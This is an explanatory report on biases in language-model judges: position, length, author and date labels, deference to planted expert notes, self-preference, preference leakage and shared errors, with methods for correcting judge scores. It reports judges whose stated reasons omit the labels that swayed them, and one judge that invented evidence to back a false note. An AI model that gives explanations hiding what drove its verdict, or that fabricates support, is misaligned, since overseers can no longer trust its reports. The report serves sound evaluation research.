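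Asking in both orders helped a little on MT-Bench but lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, and ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while every judge except Claude did so only 3% or 4% of the time with the minimal prompt. Recording inconsistent verdicts as ties could therefore match some of the human labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. Checking which of two proofs is sound is more like LLMBar, so it would be better to send inconsistent pairs to a person or a stronger judge than to record them as ties.

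Claude's agreement with people, by contrast, rose largely because it picked a winner more often. It called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties with the minimal prompt, but only 12% with the combined strategy.

Although the combined strategy improved agreement, it left Gemini Pro's formatting bias score almost unchanged at 0.74 and raised Claude's from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone lowered Gemini Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49. It also gave the best or equal-best LLMBar result for every judge among the four strategies in the table. It needs only one call, so it is the safer default for pairs with a clear winner.

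Soumik recommends converting answers to the same format before judging, but did not measure how much this helps. The conversion should do little harm to prose, but mathematics needs more care because removing the markup can damage an equation, a table or the division of a proof into cases.

If a judge returns probabilities, another way to handle order is to average them over both orders. Each answer then appears once in each position, so the judge's preference for one position cancels out without forcing a tie. For the typed decision models, this doubled the computation and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

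### Why one length correction can make matters worse

Suppose a benchmark corrects for length by subtracting 0.18, the average length score of Soumik's five judges, from each judge's score. Llama's preference for longer answers would fall from 0.44 to 0.26, and Gemini Flash's from 0.24 to 0.06. But GPT-4o's would fall from −0.04 to −0.22, and Claude's from −0.12 to −0.30. The correction would create a preference for short answers in these two judges, which had shown little or none.

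A separate correction for each model isn't enough either, because the preference also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 with the minimal prompt to 0.26 with step-by-step analysis and 0.28 with the combined strategy. Someone who measured it with the minimal prompt would conclude that GPT-4o needed no correction, then miss its clear preference for long answers after improving the prompt. Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers under the combined strategy, including the two whose agreement with people rose most.

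Length can also be a sign of quality. A proof that covers every case is usually longer than one that omits some, so a penalty on length could favour the incomplete proof. *One Bias After Another* notes that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and harm later performance. Its own method removes the length signal from a reward model's internal activity, so it requires access to the model's internals. The paper reports that this closed the gaps without lowering accuracy.

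Correcting a judge's scores from outside the model requires separating its bias toward length from the value of the extra material. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a method that uses a sample of texts scored by both the judge and people. The evaluator subtracts the average human score from the judge's score and checks whether the difference grows with length. In the paper's simulated data, it grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words, even though people also gave longer texts higher scores. The evaluator can then remove this excess from the judge's scores and keep the credit for length that people also gave. For proofs, experts who had checked the mathematics would have to provide the human scores, and the evaluator would need to repeat the measurement after changing the model or the prompt.

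## Testing for the effects of labels and hints, and whether judges admit them

Padding or reformatting an answer can change its quality as well as its appearance. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the information that comes with the answer, such as its date or author. If the verdict then changes, the quality of the text can't be the reason.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. For each pair, the model had to return its choice and a brief reason. Each prompt ended with two made-up labels, for example that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels but kept the texts in the same order, so a preference for one position could not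 explain a change in the model's choice.

### Two rates

GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of the 100 pairs when that explanation was labeled "new" and in 42 when it was labeled "old". The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 percentage points.

The paper defines this rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but the calculation gives only a net lean, like a judge's lean towards the first answer in the order test. Totals of 72 and 42 could result from anywhere between 30 and 86 flips, so a rate near zero doesn't mean the label had no effect.

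The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason. If 10 of the 200 explanations from the two runs mention the date, the rate is 5%. Even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence would not reach 100%, since the label won't have affected every verdict. Counting mentions only among the verdicts that flipped would be more informative.

### Results by judge and task

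These are the verdict shift rates in *The Silent Judge*, in percentage points towards the first label named in each column:

| Judge | Task | New over old | Human over model | Human over unknown | Model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Explanations | 16 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 4 | 22 | 6 | 5 |

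On the explanations, GPT-4o also preferred "expert" to "unknown" by 18 points. The smallest shifts are weak evidence on their own, because a shift of 4 could mean that four verdicts flipped in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. No explanation in any condition mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the shifts on stories and, in brackets, the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

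| Judge | New over old | Educated over uneducated | Human over model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) | 16 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 19 (3%) | 7 (0%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 35 (6.5%) | 45 (1.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 74 (13%) | 25 (0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

On average, the labels shifted verdicts by about 23 points on stories and 18 on explanations, but judges mentioned them less often on stories (2% against 10%). Most of the mentions came from Gemma and Qwen. On explanations, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but they still favoured the "new" answer by 37 and 32 points. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and the judges never mentioned them.

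### Newer judges

The judges in those two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of Popov's own documents on a scale of 0 to 10. The prompts differed only in the filename, which was neutral or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. With 152 ratings for each combination, the average effects were small, at most about 0.3 points.

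The effects on single documents were often larger than the averages. Gemini rated "Chen" 0.05 points below "Sergey" on average, but this hides a bonus of 0.24 on one document and a penalty of 0.35 on another. In a second experiment with 90 texts by models, all three judges rated the texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename named a model instead of a person.

Telling a judge that the work is its own has a more consistent effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models rate sets of story ideas that models had picked from a fixed list. Labeling a set as the judge's "own selection" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whether or not the label was true. On research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered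 the feasibility score by 0.12. In Popov's first experiment, putting the judge's own brand name in the filename had no consistent effect, but a brand name may be a weaker hint than a direct statement.

The judges in these experiments chose the better explanation or story, or rated the quality of writing, plans or ideas. None of the experiments used mathematics or formal logic, and Chae and colleagues say the effect on tasks with verifiable answers remains unclear. A proof gives the judge definite steps to check, which could weaken the effect of a label. But this helps only if the judge can follow the steps, so an "expert" label might distort judgments most on the hardest problems.

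### What an explanation is evidence of

When labels shift verdicts by 30 points and no explanation mentions them, the explanations omit something that affected the result. The prompt may be partly responsible. The researchers asked the judges why the chosen answer was better, and "it is clearer" answers that question more naturally than "it is newer". They did not ask the judges whether the labels had influenced them.

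Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. When judging explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, yet their verdicts shifted by 0 and −3 points. Some flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but neither judge had a clear preference for one group.

So a judge's explanation is poor evidence of what caused its verdict. It can still be good evidence about the text if it makes a claim that a reader can check. For example, a reader can check whether "Step 4 divides by x, which may be zero" is true, whatever led the judge to write it. A comment like "The argument is clear and rigorous" is less useful because it has no specific claim to check and could be written about either of two proofs.

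In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges adjust their explanations to fit labels. Five small open models compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as a traditional program's, then tried swapped labels, uninformative badges and no labels.

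Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 540 cases and summary 2 in 460. When summary 1 was labelled as the language model's, it chose summary 1 every time. When the labels were swapped, it still chose summary 1 in 800 cases. The labels clearly changed its verdicts, but it didn't simply favour the language model's label, or it would have switched to summary 2 after the swap.

The explanations changed even when the verdict did not. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), the average change was between 0.75 and 0.81. These values look too high, because under the paper's formula 0.75 means the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for two comments on the same summaries. A change in wording also doesn't show that the judge built its explanation around the verdict, since small changes to a prompt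 often change the wording of the output. By a second measure, explanations leaned towards the label about 43% of the time for Mistral 7B and 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but 10% or less for the other three models.

In another test, the researchers corrected the swapped labels after the judges had given their verdicts, and the judges then changed between 76% and 85% of those verdicts. Being asked again may account for many of these changes. Mistral had chosen summary 1 every time under both arrangements of the labels, so the correction shouldn't have affected its choice, but Mistral still changed 76% of its verdicts.

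The most stable judges had to quote passages as evidence for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, score the summaries using only that evidence, and then rank them. They called between 82% and 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels, and the later correction changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. When the prompt named the four criteria without requiring quotations, labels still influenced the judges, and Gemma's choices of summary 1 rose from 97 without labels to 680 with them.

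This is promising, but the test doesn't show how well the method picks the better text when there is one, because a judge that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly stable. Tapwal and colleagues also tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

### Labels that carry information

A hidden influence does not always make a verdict wrong. If two stories are equally good, a label can decide between them without causing an error. The swapped-label studies did not compare the verdicts with known correct answers. Labels can also be useful, because tax advice from 1950 is probably out of date, and experts make fewer mistakes in their own field than outsiders do.

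Judges sometimes err by ignoring a label. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), judges saw several news reports repeating a false claim about an invented person, with a note that all were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note and accepted none of the false claims. Two locally run models ignored the note.

How much weight a label should get depends on the evidence the judge already has. Suppose a judge gives a proof a 50% chance of being sound, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time calls it flawed. If their errors are independent, the chance that the proof is sound falls to 20%. But if the judge has checked every step and puts the chance at 99%, the same report should lower that only to about 96%.

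One good reason to hide even informative labels from a judge is that someone who asks for a second opinion on a proof often knows who wrote it. If the author's reputation has also influenced the judge's verdict, that person will count the reputation twice.

### Judges that can inspect the work

Some judges can use tools to run code, query databases and open files. They should depend less on other people's opinions because they can gather their own evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges on tasks involving databases, files, web research, terminal commands and software repairs. Each judge assessed an AI agent's work three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. The judge then assessed the same work three more times with a note in which an expert confidently claimed the opposite of that verdict.

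In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. With a false note from an expert saying the agent had failed, it confirmed the same facts but failed the work with 0.70 confidence. If these confidences are treated as probabilities, the change would be reasonable only if the expert was right about 99.6% of the time. Unlike the judges in *The Silent Judge*, this one admitted that it was deferring to the expert, which makes its wrong verdict easier to find.

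The table gives the overall results, with the middle two columns calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

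The judge that was most accurate without the note became the least accurate with it. But all four changed their verdicts more often when they had been wrong, so they weren't deferring blindly. The notes were also wrong unusually often, because they always contradicted the judge, which was right more than 70% of the time. The share of correct verdicts overturned ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software repairs to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, though the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts.

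Three people read 97 of the cases in which a note had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. By majority, they found that in 73% the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. In 18% it had stopped checking too soon, and in 9% it had invented support for the note. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work, falsely claiming that the agent had sorted a backup copy.

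Judges overturned an average of 11% of their correct verdicts when the note came from someone who admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete, compared with 31% when it came from the confident expert. Some of the 11% may be due to chance. In a separate test on Sonnet, a note from an expert had about twice the effect of one from another model judge.

### Hiding labels and checking the quoted steps

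Warning the judge reduces the harm from misleading hints, but also the benefit from accurate ones. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when judges had an incomplete record for checking whether documents were up to date. After a warning about the record, three of the four judges caught most or all of the faults they had missed, but their false alarms also returned. They seemed to switch from relying on the record to ignoring it, without assessing each item.

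It is safer to remove authors' names, dates, filenames and earlier verdicts before the judge sees the work. If a date affects correctness, as with tax rules, it belongs in the question, where it applies to every answer. An earlier verdict can still help catch mistakes after the judge has recorded its own. If the two disagree, a person can check the disputed step.

A swapped-label check can show whether any remaining hints matter. The evaluator attaches false labels to a sample of sound and flawed solutions, swaps the labels, and counts every verdict that changes, not just the net difference. Repeating some prompts unchanged shows how many changes to expect by chance. The labels should reach the judge the same way they do in real use. For one document, Popov found that Claude's name raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating by 0.69 points when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28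 when the judge opened an uploaded file.

The judge should also quote the steps behind its verdict and say what is wrong with them. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the solution, and a person or another judge can check the objection without seeing the overall verdict. The labels still need to be hidden, though. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet cite evidence for each requirement, it still reversed 16% of its correct verdicts because of the note, down from 18%. The judge of the customer records had also cited the right evidence, then overruled it. A program can prevent this by working out the final verdict from the judge's findings on each step, so that the judge can't confirm every step and still fail the work.

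## Testing whether a judge favours its own or related models

A judge may still favour its own solutions after the author's name is removed, because the style remains. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because quality is usually in dispute. If a strong model picks its own solutions over a weaker model's nine times out of ten, it may be biased, or its solutions may be better. G-Eval's higher scores for GPT-3.5's summaries were ambiguous for the same reason.

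Problems with known answers help to separate the two explanations:

| Judge's own answer | Rival's answer | If the judge picks its own |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The preference is deserved |
| Wrong | Right | The preference is undeserved |
| Right | Right | Correctness doesn't settle it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correctness doesn't settle it |

The telling cases are those where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right.

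### When the judge is wrong and its rival is right

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collected such cases from 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming tasks. Each of eleven open models compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals. It judged each pair in both orders, without writing any reasoning.

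When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. In maths comparisons where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it picked its own. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 comparisons, and it picks that answer in 94 of those 95. If it also picks its own answer in 4 of the 5 comparisons where that answer is wrong, then 94 of its 98 votes for itself are correct, or 96%. But it still picked its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

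The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it gives each of the seven rivals equal weight, and five of the seven figures are exactly 100%, which suggests that each comes from only a few problems. The figure against GPT-4o was 53%. The trend within the Qwen2.5 family is better evidence, since the average rose from 57% for the 7B model to 71% for the 32B and 86% for the 72B. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers only 34% of the time.

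Having the judge reason first helped. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B's rate fell from 71% to 56% when it wrote out its reasoning. A related model trained to write long reasoning chains, which judged its own answers in the same way, had a rate of 35%.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that models judge poorly on questions they get wrong, so the judge might have fallen for the same kind of answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer it competed against stayed the same. Self-preference is then

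excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older method remained, and about half of the individual results lost their statistical significance. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Judge | Task | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 32.9 | −4.7 |
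| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Maths | 42.7 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Knowledge | 43.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge | 62.0 | 19.3 |

Judges differed widely around the overall figure. For the smaller ones, almost none of the apparent self-preference remained. Qwen2.5-72B would have picked another model's wrong maths answer about 34% of the time, but it picked its own 54% of the time, so more than a third of its apparent self-preference remained. That result rests on only 20 problems, because the model made so few mistakes. On the knowledge questions, 7 of the 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

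Chen and colleagues showed that judges often choose their own wrong answers, and Roytburg and colleagues showed that most of those choices have little to do with who wrote the answer. The two studies therefore differ mainly on why judges make these choices, and the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing the judge with another model removes self-preference, but it doesn't help if the problem is just as hard for the new judge.

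One objection to the swap is that the replacement may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

They also found that reasoning first reduced the excess for some judges but seemed to increase it for the Qwen models. This is consistent with the improvement that Chen and colleagues reported, since reasoning can help a judge reject more wrong answers overall even if it remains more lenient towards its own.

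### Whether judges recognise their own text

An early explanation for self-preference was that judges recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries written by people, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test they asked a model which of two summaries of the same article was better, and in another they asked which one it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time.

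The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and some of those preferences must have been mistaken. If, for example, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's for 70% of the articles, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own for 60%, then both models prefer their own for at least 30% of the articles, and at least one of them must be wrong in each of those cases.

To study the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The judges did not generally favour the fine-tuned models' summaries over the originals, so the training had not simply improved the summaries. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as finding the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and the link between recognition and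 preference held for these models too.

This shows that training a model to recognise its own text can also make it prefer that text, but not that recognition explains the preferences of a judge without that training. In both tests, the model chose between two numbered summaries, so a model trained to give the number of its own summary may have kept doing so when the question changed. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, but say they haven't fully validated it.

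The preference itself is also in doubt. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to pick the worse summary when they had written it than when another model had.

### Comparing judges on open questions

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on answers of equal quality, because most writing tasks have no right answer. Twenty models answered 100 general requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10. Answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

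LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers had it compare equal answers by other models, and it picked a designated one in both orders 43% of the time. The 31-point difference is its self-preference score.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores near zero. A judge's capability was a poor predictor of its self-preference. When the difference in quality was large, LongCat picked the better answer 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 84% and DeepSeek-V3-0324 82%, but Claude's self-preference score was −23 and DeepSeek's was 2. Chen and colleagues had found that stronger models were more likely to stick with their own wrong answers. Both results can be true, because a judge may defend its mistakes without favouring its own answer when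 choosing between two good ones.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't, by its definition, remove general preferences for a style, as they intended it to. It counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so a judge with consistent preferences gets 50% whatever those preferences are. A judge that favours bullet points and also writes in them would still get a high self-preference score. Some of the negative scores are also doubtful, because DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did barely better than guessing even when one answer was much better. The prompt may have caused this by calling for a single letter, since these models normally reason first.

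*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks outside judges gave it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even when that answer rarely came first. This measure may exaggerate the effect, because an outside judge that ranks its own answer higher pushes the others down. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt did not weaken the preference. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

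A simple comparison of scores can wrongly suggest that a judge favours or disfavours its own work. Without controls, Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. Once the researchers controlled for other differences between the selections, the apparent self-preference disappeared.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

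A judge may also favour related models. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies judges that handle both images and text, reports a preference within the Qwen family in 9 of 12 pairings.

Some related models are harder to identify because developers often train new models on text written by other models. If GPT-4o wrote a model's training data, that model may pick up habits that GPT-4o rewards as a judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then training three copies of a small model, one on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other on general requests.

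The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and its result with its own teacher is a fifth higher, so the score is 20%. (The published score averages this over both students.)

With students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score only compares two judges with each other, so a score near zero doesn't prove that they are impartial. If GPT-4o and Llama favour the same style, they will agree about each other's students, and the score won't reflect that shared preference.

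The effect was smaller when the judge and the teacher were less closely related:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold. The score was lowest for mathematics and other questions with definite answers, which is reassuring for judging final results. The study doesn't show whether the same holds for proofs, where a judge also has to decide whether an argument is complete.

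The judges favoured these students even though they did about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked to identify their own students' answers. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Shared preferences in style and formatting are therefore enough to produce this kind of favouritism, even when the judge can't recognise its student's answers.

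### Mistakes that models share

A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging will approve that model's faulty reasoning even if it has no preference for that model's style.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement calculated from the two models' accuracy. For example, if two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

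Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to hard questions as right or wrong, without a reference. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

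Using a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This happened more often between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

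A reference would expose a mistake shared by the judge and the author, because neither's answer would match it. Without a reference, how many wrong answers the judge accepts depends heavily on how often it and the author are wrong on the same questions. Suppose the author gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and the judge gets 10 wrong. The judge passes an answer only if it matches the judge's own, and when both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 2 questions, and the judge will pass about 1.2 of the 20 wrong answers, or 6%. If both are wrong on 8 questions, the judge will pass 4.8 wrong answers, or 24%, even though its own accuracy is still 90%.

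Models probably give matching wrong answers less often when there are no options to choose from. But a proof has no final answer to compare, and a judge can miss a flaw in it without making the same explicit error as its author. If the author never considered the case x = 0, a judge with similar habits may not think of it either, and the omission leaves no false statement for the judge to notice.

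### What panels and other remedies can do

The simplest precaution is to keep a model from judging itself or its own family. Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking for this reason. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, but not the mistakes that models from different companies share. It also requires knowing which models are related, and many developers don't disclose whose outputs they trained on.

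Another approach is to combine judges from different families. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Verga and colleagues as an example of the hope that several models together will avoid failing in the same way. How well this works depends on how often the judges fail together. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of proofs and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

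3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

If the three judges always err on the same proofs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy. If they give the same verdicts on half of the proofs and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 15.2% of the time.

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof is even more sensitive to shared errors. Three judges that each accept 20% of flawed proofs will unanimously accept 0.8% of them if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always err on the same proofs. Grayzel's three judges unanimously accepted 6.8% of the flawed proofs, about 14 times the 0.5% expected from their individual error rates if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies err together partly because some flawed proofs are harder to spot than others.

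It therefore makes sense to choose a panel by comparing the mistakes its judges make. An evaluator can give candidate judges a set of proofs with known flaws and count how many flaws both judges in each pair miss. A judge that misses different flaws from the rest of the panel may add more than a slightly more accurate one that misses the same flaws. But if it is much weaker than the others, its extra errors can outweigh the benefit.

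Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had strongly favoured their own answers. Most of that average comes from LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9%. The other three models' scores fell by only about 19% on average.

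Paraphrasing is meant to hide the style of the model that wrote an answer. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers by "students", the models trained on a judge's outputs. Removing the answers' style reduced the leakage score, which measures judges' bias towards their students, from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini. Removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Paraphrasing failed in a more realistic test, where GPT-4 judged its students' answers and people had already chosen the better answer. The researchers measured the gap between how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students and how often it wrongly favoured their rivals. The gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it the most, to 7.3.

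A model that paraphrases a proof may fill in a missing step or drop a necessary condition, which would leave the judge assessing a different argument. Even a perfect paraphrase keeps the reasoning the same, so it can't help a judge see a gap that both the judge and the proof's author miss. Finding such a gap takes a check that fails in different ways from the models, such as running the code, substituting the answer back into the problem, comparing it with a verified reference or asking an expert.

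## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting its scores

Experts rarely have time to grade everything a model judge grades, but they can grade a sample. Comparing their verdicts with the judge's shows how often the judge passes unsound work and how often it fails sound work. Researchers can then use those error rates to correct the judge's pass rate and estimate how much of the work is sound. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

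For proofs that either pass or fail, the procedure is:

1. Run the judge on every proof, and record its exact version, prompt and settings.
2. Draw some of the proofs at random for people to grade.
3. Hide the judge's verdicts and the authors' names from the graders.
4. Work out the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates on the graded proofs.
5. Correct the judge's overall pass rate, and report the result with its margin of error.

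The sample has to be random. If people check only the proofs that the judge passed, they can find false acceptances but not false rejections. Hiding the judge's verdicts stops them from influencing people's grades, as they may have in Ma and colleagues' study.

### Correcting a pass rate

Statisticians call the share of sound proofs that a judge accepts its sensitivity, and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects its specificity. If p is the judge's pass rate and θ the true share of sound proofs, then

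p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the sound proofs that pass and the second the flawed ones. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 50% of the proofs. The estimated share of sound proofs is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30/0.70, or about 43%.

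The size and direction of the correction depend on the true share of sound proofs. With these error rates, the judge's mistakes cancel out when two-thirds of the proofs are sound. Its pass rate is too high when fewer are sound and too low when more are. A model with 10% sound proofs would score 27%, and one with 90% would score 83%, so a real gap of 80 points would shrink to 56.

### The margin of error

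The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge sees a limited number of proofs and because people have graded only some of them. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

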